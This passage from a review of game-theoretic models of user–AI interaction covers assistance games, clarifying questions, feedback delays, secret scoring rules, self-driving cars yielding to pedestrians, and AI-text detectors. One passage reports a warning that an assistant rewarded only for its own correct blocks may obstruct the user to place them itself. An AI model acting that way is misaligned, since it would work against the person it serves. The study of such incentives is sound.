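Making one of each lowers the user's immediate reward by 0.02 and raises the later reward by 4.10. It is the better choice when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). By symmetry, it stops being better when θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). The system's best replies stay the same once it expects users to behave this way, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because most users have a clear preference that their ordinary choice already reveals.

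People change their behaviour to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, had 60 people move through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them two points. Some participants only had to reach the goal. Others knew that another person would watch their route and apply the lesson to a new grid, which would add to the participant's bonus. The first group took efficient routes, while the second made detours across several safe colours and sometimes looped on them. A standard learning program inferred the tiles' values better from the second group's routes. But the participants thought they were teaching a person, and might teach a machine differently.

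### Reading too much or too little into an action

Teaching helps only if the system recognises it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a user who is just doing the task "literal". They ask whether it is worse for the system to mistake a teacher for a literal user or a literal user for a teacher.

In their example, a robot watches a user walk in order to learn whether grass is off limits. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal user chooses grass or pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both kinds of user stay on the pavement.

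Suppose the user takes the pavement, and the robot initially thought grass was as likely to be allowed as forbidden. If the robot assumes a literal user, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes a teacher, it puts the probability at zero. Suppose also that crossing the grass later is worth 6 if it is allowed and −2 if it is forbidden, both invented values, and that keeping off is worth 0. The robot that assumes a literal user expects 6 × ⅓ − 2 × ⅔, or about 0.67, from crossing, so it crosses. The table shows average payoffs.

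| | User teaches | User is literal |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot assumes a teacher** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Robot assumes a literal user** | 2 | 2 |

Treating a literal user as a teacher is the worse mistake here, because the robot then avoids allowed grass that the user merely happened not to walk on. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, this mistake is at least as harmful as treating a teacher as a literal user. The argument starts with a teacher and a robot designed for a teacher, then makes three changes, none of which can raise the payoff. The first replaces the robot with one designed for a literal user, which can't help because the original robot was a best response to the teacher. The second replaces the teacher with a literal user, who does no better than the teacher with that robot. The third brings back the original robot, which can't help because the other robot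 was a best response to the literal user. The first change creates the pair in which a teacher is treated as a literal user, and the third creates the pair in which a literal user is treated as a teacher, so the payoff in the latter is the same or lower.

The theorem doesn't account for how common each kind of user is. In the grass example, a robot does better by assuming that its user is teaching if more than a third of users teach.

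Milli and Dragan then tested both assumptions on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. As the theorem predicts, the program that expected teachers did worse with literal participants than the literal program did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal program also did slightly better than the program that expected teachers when participants were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. In simulations with ideal teachers, the program that expected teachers did better.

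Real teachers therefore differed from the model. The literal model described 30 per cent of them better than the teaching model did. But when the researchers simulated that mixture, the program based on the teaching model was still right 90 per cent of the time, more often than the one based on the literal model. So people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways the researchers did not identify. A model that predicted people's moves more accurately didn't help the program infer their goals. Such a model can gain most of its accuracy on moves whose meaning is obvious, while the program needs a better model for the ambiguous ones.

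Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a system should expect its user to be teaching it. They show that a user may have no way to correct a literal system. In one example, the literal robot crosses the grass no matter what the user does.

In their example, a user and a robot take turns adding blocks to a tower. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot initially gives A a probability of b, and the user adds a block at the side, a literal robot raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b). If b is less than one third, the new probability is still below one half, so the robot completes B. Starting with a block on top would also lead to B, so a user who wants A can't get it. A robot that expects the user to teach it takes a side block to mean A, whatever the initial probability,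 because a user who wanted B would have started with the top block, which fits only B.

Suppose one user in five wants A. With teachers, this robot always builds the right shape, while a literal robot is right 80 per cent of the time. With literal users, the literal robot is still right 80 per cent of the time, but this robot is right only 60 per cent of the time, because half the users who want B start at the side. When few users teach, a literal robot is right more often overall, but it builds the wrong shape for users with an unusual goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that their method is optimal when users can signal every goal without slowing down the task, but they have not tested it with people.

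### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A user builds a house in a version of Minecraft by following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

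A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing moves. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the user's next actions, and a search procedure uses those predictions to compare possible moves.

The researchers compared it with two assistants modelled on common products. One predicted what the user would do next and did it when confident, like an autocomplete tool for programmers. The other had additional training to imitate an expert human assistant, much as developers train chatbots on example answers. The table shows results with a simulated user.

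| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Part of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house four times: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied, and they were not told which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

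The AssistanceZero study is good evidence that a program can help someone whose goal it has to infer, though the sample was small and the study covered only one task. It doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, which the researchers left out because it was hard to apply to this task. The study mainly tested the system's side of the game. AssistanceZero learned to respond to a fixed model of how people build, and the researchers did not measure whether participants changed how they built in order to teach it.

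The quality of the assistant depended heavily on the choice of user model. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight, and the two that assumed nearly optimal play were the worst at predicting real people and produced the worst assistants. The models that led to the best assistants combined imitation of recorded players with some planning. As in Milli and Dragan's experiment, a theoretically neat model of the user worked poorly for helping real people.

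### Asking, acting and waiting for a correction

A system that can talk can ask people what they want instead of relying on hints in their behaviour, but questions take up the user's time. Suppose an assistant is 70 per cent sure what a request means, the right result is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth nothing. Acting immediately is worth 7 on average. If asking a question reveals what the request means but reduces the value by 2, asking is worth 8. But if the user can correct a wrong result, and doing so reduces the value by 4, acting first is worth 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 8.8 on average, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

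*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model make this comparison. The model lists possible meanings of a request, predicts how the user might answer a question and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, whether or not a question would have helped. Language models played the users in these tests, and they may answer more patiently and consistently than people do.

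*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compared an assistant trained on simulated users with its untrained version in a study of 76 people. With the trained assistant, people got results closer to the intended target, answered fewer questions (an average of 2.8 instead of 4.9) and finished sooner (in about 440 seconds instead of 534). When the number of questions was the same, conversations with the trained assistant were about 190 words longer, so counting questions alone overstates how much effort the training saved.

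### Whose reward is it?

The basic model assumes that each user has one fixed goal. Real users make mistakes, change their minds and sometimes want things they would rather not want, like the listener who plays distracting songs while trying to work. Most assistance games treat mistakes as random noise around a true goal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) improves on this by allowing for people who are careful about some aspects of a task and careless about others. The robot explains which aspects a demonstration left unclear and asks for another. But noise poorly describes someone with two conflicting wishes, because the system must still determine which one to serve.

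Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the user's goal change from round to round. Their learning methods eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee holds only if the changes don't depend on what the system does, and the researchers prove fundamental limits on learning to help when the changes do. The guarantee therefore leaves out the case that matters most for recommenders and chatbots, where the system's behaviour can change what people want.

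When several users disagree, they again have a reason to mislead the system, as raters do when they exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting in which users first make choices for themselves and a robot then acts to maximise their total payoff. To mislead the robot, a user has to choose something they like less. Suppose a false choice lowers the user's payoff by 3 at first, but raises it by 0.1 with each of the robot's later decisions. The user loses 1 overall if the robot makes 20 decisions, but gains 7 if it makes 100. The initial loss can therefore discourage lying when the robot learns about as often as it acts, but not when a short demonstration determines what it does for years. Fickinger and colleagues also propose a method in which users share control of the system while it learns what they want.

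The theory applies least well to firms with aims of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with economists' models of employers and employees, in which conflict arises because employees have their own desires. They argue that misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry", since a designer who could write down the right reward could program it. This holds if the designer wants to serve the user, but a video service that earns money from viewing time may know that a user wants to stop watching and still have a reason to keep them watching.

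Changing the reward can bring the conflict back. To make training easier, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding one of their assistants only for the blocks it placed correctly itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by preventing the user from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

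## Which design choices change what each side can do?

Designers can change how a system treats its user by changing its reward, but they can also change other parts of the game. For example, taking the median of raters' reports removes the gain from exaggerating, and using a no-swap-regret learner limits what an exploiter can earn in the long run. A wait before each hint makes copying slower, and the speed of retraining affects which side leads. Designers can also decide how soon the system uses feedback, what users can see, what the system commits to, and how much either side loses by misleading the other.

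### Waiting before using feedback

A user who misleads a learning system usually accepts a loss now for a gain later. A designer can make this unprofitable by postponing the gain. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) analyses this approach for a system that meets the same user many times without knowing the user's payoffs. The user values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, perhaps because they may stop using the service.

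In an invented example, a shop's pricing program offers a regular customer a daily coffee for $0.60, and the coffee is worth $0.80 to the customer. Refusing it once costs the customer $0.20. If the program responds by charging $0.40 from the next day on, the customer saves $0.20 every day. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.9, those savings are worth 0.20 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $1.80 today, so refusing is worthwhile. If the price cut comes D days after the refusal, the savings are worth only 2 × 0.9^D dollars. At 22 days, that is just under $0.20, and the customer does better to buy the coffee.

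The general argument doesn't depend on what the user is planning. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the system ignores each action for D rounds, everything the user can gain from misleading it is worth at most

γ^D/(1 − γ).

A user who plans well will therefore never give up more than this in any round. To keep the amount below ε, Haghtalab and colleagues set D to

ln(1/[(1 − γ)ε])/(1 − γ),

rounded up. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the delay is 53 rounds. With a more patient user, for whom γ = 0.99, it is about 760.

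Delaying the system's use of feedback by D rounds slows its learning. The simplest method runs D copies of the learning program in rotation, so each copy's feedback is D rounds old by the time that copy acts again. The system's losses while it learns can then be up to D times as large as without the delay.

For pricing, the paper gives a cheaper method. The program tests a price in the middle of the range where the customer's valuation could lie. Before testing again, it waits and charges a low price that the customer is sure to accept. Each test shortens the range by a quarter instead of a half, because the program leaves a margin for small deceptions. With γ = 0.9, narrowing the range to a hundredth of its original width takes about 16 tests and 950 days, compared with seven days for a customer who never tries to mislead the program. The waiting costs the shop less than it would at a fixed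 low price, because the low price rises as the range narrows.

If the designer doesn't know how patient the user is, the program can run several copies with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combine what they learn. Users also have to believe the delay is real. A shop has a reason to use fresh data at once, so Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that holds the data back. The delay also slows the system's response to honest feedback, and a user who finds a flaw can exploit it until the system reacts.

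### Keeping the rule secret

Organisations that score people often hide their rules to prevent gaming, but people still guess. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project that collected data from the public to work out the secret formula behind SCHUFA, a German credit score. It defines the price of opacity as the rule's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it.

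Secrecy can also hurt the institution. In the bank example from the section on strategic classification, applicants' credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those above 60 will repay, and each applicant is willing to buy up to 10 points. With a public cutoff of 70, the bank makes no mistakes. If it hides the cutoff and applicants guess 65, those who start between 60 and 65 buy just enough points to reach 65, and those between 65 and 70 buy none. The bank rejects both groups, although all of them would have repaid. A 5-point error in the applicants' guess therefore leads the bank to misjudge 10 per cent of all applicants.

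Secrecy can help a bank that has not prepared for gaming. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 60, the 10 per cent of applicants who start just below it raise their scores and get in. If the bank hides the cutoff and applicants guess 55, nobody who starts below 60 gets in, and the bank makes no mistakes.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a decision rule secret increases errors whenever the share of applicants whose result changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct only mistakes that the public rule would have made, so above that threshold most of the changes are new mistakes. In their model, every change turns an acceptance into a rejection.

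They also simulated applicants using 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. When a rule designed to withstand gaming was kept secret, its error rate rose by about 9 percentage points if applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points even if they had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, the secret rule wrongly refused about half of the qualified applicants whom a public rule would have accepted. One simulated applicant would have got a loan if she had left her details unchanged, but almost all her contacts had been refused, so she changed them and was refused too. The simulation defined "qualified" by Prosper's risk score rather than by whether a loan was repaid. Real applicants may also guess better or worse than simulated ones.

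Changing the rule often doesn't make secrecy safer. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who know only past rules, such as students who see earlier years' admission cutoffs. They respond to an average of those rules, giving less weight to older ones. If each rule gets 90 per cent of the weight of the one after it, the decision-maker in the worst case makes roughly ten times as many mistakes as with public rules. Hiding the rule makes it harder for an institution to predict how people will respond, and it needs that prediction to choose a good rule.

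### Showing users what their next move will do

Designers also decide what users can see of their own situation. In pointer experiments by Isa and colleagues, people who saw only their current cost did better against a faster machine because they learned to lead it.

The machine did best at a medium speed, where its cost was close to zero. Play then ended about halfway between the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria, which is where the machine's cost is lowest in this game. Someone tuning the speed to benefit the machine would therefore choose a slower machine than someone tuning it to benefit the user.

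One group saw a grid of shaded dots that showed nearby costs as if the machine stayed still. At the medium speed, this group's cost rose instead of falling. The researchers suggest that people rely on the grid when they can't anticipate the machine. When the machine is fast, a light spot darkens as the pointer reaches it, so people can see that the grid is wrong and may learn to ignore it.

More information can therefore make users worse off if it leaves out how the system will react. A map that shows drivers where fares are highest has the same flaw if fares fall as soon as drivers arrive. A display that showed the machine's reaction might help people lead, but the experiment did not test one.

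### The car that always gives way

When an AI system commits to a policy, the user's best response changes, so a considerate policy can invite exploitation. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball's summary of the analysis, explains that pedestrians now usually wait even when they have right of way, because a driver might be drunk or distracted. If a self-driving car always stops, pedestrians can step out whenever it has enough room to brake.

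In *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (2022), Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated a similar game between a human driver and a self-driving car on a narrow road. Each cell gives the driver's payoff first and the car's second.

| | Car gives way | Car holds its course |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver gives way** | 65.5, 65.5 | 17.9, 96.8 |
| **Driver pushes on** | 96.8, 17.9 | −69.2, −69.2 |

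If the car's makers promise that it will always give way, the driver does best to push on and gets 96.8, leaving the car with 17.9. If the driver knew that the car would never give way, the driver would give way and the payoffs would be reversed. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so whichever side can commit to holding its course gets the higher payoff.

The car can deter the driver from pushing on by holding its course only some of the time. Pushing on gains the driver 31.3 if the car gives way and loses 87.1 if it doesn't, so it stops being worthwhile once the car holds its course more than 31.3/(31.3 + 87.1), or about 26 per cent, of the time. At 27 per cent, a driver who cares only about these payoffs gives way, and the car's average payoff is 74.

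A car that sometimes holds its course can be safer than one that always gives way, but this depends on drivers learning about the policy and giving way in response. In the simulation, the risk of a crash is 1.09 per thousand encounters when the car always gives way and drivers push on. If the car holds its course 27 per cent of the time, the risk falls to 0.86 when drivers respond by giving way, but rises to 1.19 if they keep pushing on.

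Zhang and colleagues prove that drivers who adapt to their own payoffs will eventually push on every time against a car that always gives way. They assume that drivers ignore small long-term risks, and their simulation included no real drivers. In two of their four driving situations, the safest outcome was for one side to push on. On a hazardous narrow road, this quickly settles who should go first. Among fast-moving cars, slowing down to give way can make a crash more likely.

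### What happens on real roads

People who know that a robotaxi won't run them over have already trapped passengers by blocking the car. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a Waymo robotaxi and asked its passenger for her number. In an attack reported in SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), the car drove off only after the man hitting and blocking it had stepped far enough away. These cases show that blocking the car works, but not how common it is.

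Waymo has since made its cars less deferential. According to *The Wall Street Journal*'s *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the cars used to wait when another car reached a stop sign at the same time as they did. They have become less patient with pedestrians and will now cross a double line to pass a parked truck. Waymo describes this behaviour as "confidently assertive".

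Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a car that sometimes did not give way. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. Whenever a collision was possible, a program set the car to either full or half speed. The car became more likely to slow down as it and the pedestrian got closer, but there was always some chance that it would not.

Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the contested moments and the car in 43 per cent. This split is weak evidence of how well the threat worked, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after each loss and further away after each win, which pushes the result towards a tie. The study also had no comparison car that always gave way. The way people approached the car is better evidence. They became more likely to slow down as the distance shrank, much as the theory predicts.

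The theory fitted best if participants considered a clash with the car only as bad as a three-second delay. That is plausible for a car limited to 0.2 metres per second, and being uncomfortably close to it may have counted as a clash. Participants also knew that a person on board could stop the car. In all three emergency stops, the pedestrians said they had been testing that person and would otherwise have been less aggressive. A visible safety override can therefore cancel the threat posed by the car. Soni and Fox suggest that a car could deter pedestrians with a larger chance of coming uncomfortably close instead of a very small chance of a collision.

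Another option is to hide which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that people can exploit these cars only if they can recognise them. Suppose that in the narrow-road game, human drivers hold their course half the time and self-driving cars never do. If nobody can tell them apart, pushing on is worthwhile only when self-driving cars exceed about 47 per cent of traffic, so hiding them no longer protects them once they become common.

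Cities can also change the game. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three scenarios from Millard-Ball. Pedestrians might take over city centres, governments might restrain them with fences and fines, or people might keep driving themselves because human drivers get through traffic faster.

### Detectors that users can evade

A designer can also try to catch users who mislead a system, but users then adapt to the detector. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models this for detectors of AI-written text. A writer chooses how much of the work to give a language model and how much to edit the result. The detector flags text with too much of one trait, such as words that language models overuse, and a flagged writer receives a penalty.

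In the model, a detector can make some people use AI more. In an invented example, a perfect report is worth 30 to its writer, and each stock phrase lowers that by 1. The writer's own draft would contain 10 stock phrases and a chatbot's would contain 20, but using the chatbot saves effort worth 8. Editing lowers the writer's payoff by 6.5, plus 0.7 for each phrase removed.

| | Writer drafts it | Chatbot drafts it |
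|---|---|---|
| **Unedited** | 20 | 18 |
| **Edited** | 16.5 | 17.5 |

Without a detector, the writer drafts the report and leaves it unedited. Now suppose a detector flags both the writer's unedited draft and the chatbot's, which can happen because detectors make mistakes about human writing. Being flagged lowers a draft's value by 5, so the unedited drafts are worth only 15 and 13. The writer therefore has the chatbot draft the report and then edits out the stock phrases. Someone who has to edit anyway has less reason to avoid the chatbot's quirks.

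A detector can also lower the quality of writing, even when it looks for a bad trait. Suppose a chatbot's stock phrases lower a report's quality by 10 points, but the better evidence it provides raises quality by 15. If editing out the phrases takes too much work and the writer gives up the chatbot to avoid being flagged, the report ends up 5 points worse than it would have been with the chatbot.

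In this model, the detector does reliably reduce the trait it measures. That trait rises when people get access to a language model and falls when the detector is introduced. Jagadeesan and colleagues found that this rise and fall has become more common among words in research abstracts since language models spread. A fall in telltale words such as "delve" is therefore poor evidence that people are using AI less. The paper proves that higher AI use and lower quality are possible for some writers, but doesn't measure how many writers respond in these ways.

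### Limiting how much users can mislead

If a system can't detect every false signal, its designer can still limit how much false signalling users can do. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) works out how much such a limit helps a system that learns from a user's actions.

In one version of their model, a user and a program share a job of size 10, and only the user knows the size. The user's loss is the square of the amount left undone plus the square of their own effort. The program always contributes a fifth of its estimate of the size, which it bases on the user's effort. If the user is honest, the program contributes 2 and the user 4, which leaves 4 undone, so the user's loss is 4² + 4² = 32.

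Suppose the user keeps contributing 4.4 instead. If we ignore random noise, the program estimates the size as 11 and contributes 2.2. The user's cost falls to 3.4² + 4.4², or about 30.9, while the program's rises from 40 to 40.6. To maintain the deception, the user has to contribute more in each round than is best for them in that round. Once the program contributes 2.2, the user could lower their cost by 0.5 by contributing 3.9.

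The manipulation budget is a cap on the total of these extra costs. With a budget of 50, the user can keep up the deception for 100 rounds, however long the game lasts. Güçlü and colleagues prove that the system's unavoidable loss over T rounds grows in proportion to

max{log T, min(C, T)},

where C is the budget. When C is small, the loss comes mostly from noise and grows very slowly. When C is larger, the loss grows in step with it, and no learning rule can avoid this, although a simple one does as well as possible. A designer therefore has more to gain from reducing the budget, for example by limiting how many ratings each account can submit, than from a cleverer way of learning.

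A little manipulation can help the system. If its learning rule tends to underestimate the size of jobs, a user who exaggerates slightly brings its estimate closer to the truth. In the paper's example, as the limit on how much the user can exaggerate increases, the system's loss first falls, then rises once the exaggeration outweighs the bias.

### What each choice removes, opens and costs

Most of these choices close off one strategy and make another more attractive.

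| Design choice | Strategy it removes or weakens | Strategy it opens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the use of feedback | Taking a loss now to mislead the system later | Exploiting a flaw until the system reacts | Slower learning |
| Hide the rule | Aiming exactly at the cutoff | Guessing the rule from other people's results | Rejection of qualified people |
| Show costs as if the system will not react | Leading a system that adapts | Following the display | Higher costs for users at some speeds |
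| Always give way | Winning by holding course | Pushing in without risk | Delays and trapped passengers |
| Sometimes hold course | Pushing in without risk | Testing the safety override | A real risk of collision |
| Detect a telltale trait | Submitting text that shows the trait | Editing the trait out | False alarms and sometimes worse text |
| Limit manipulation | Large or lasting deception | Small deceptions within the limit | Less feedback from honest users |
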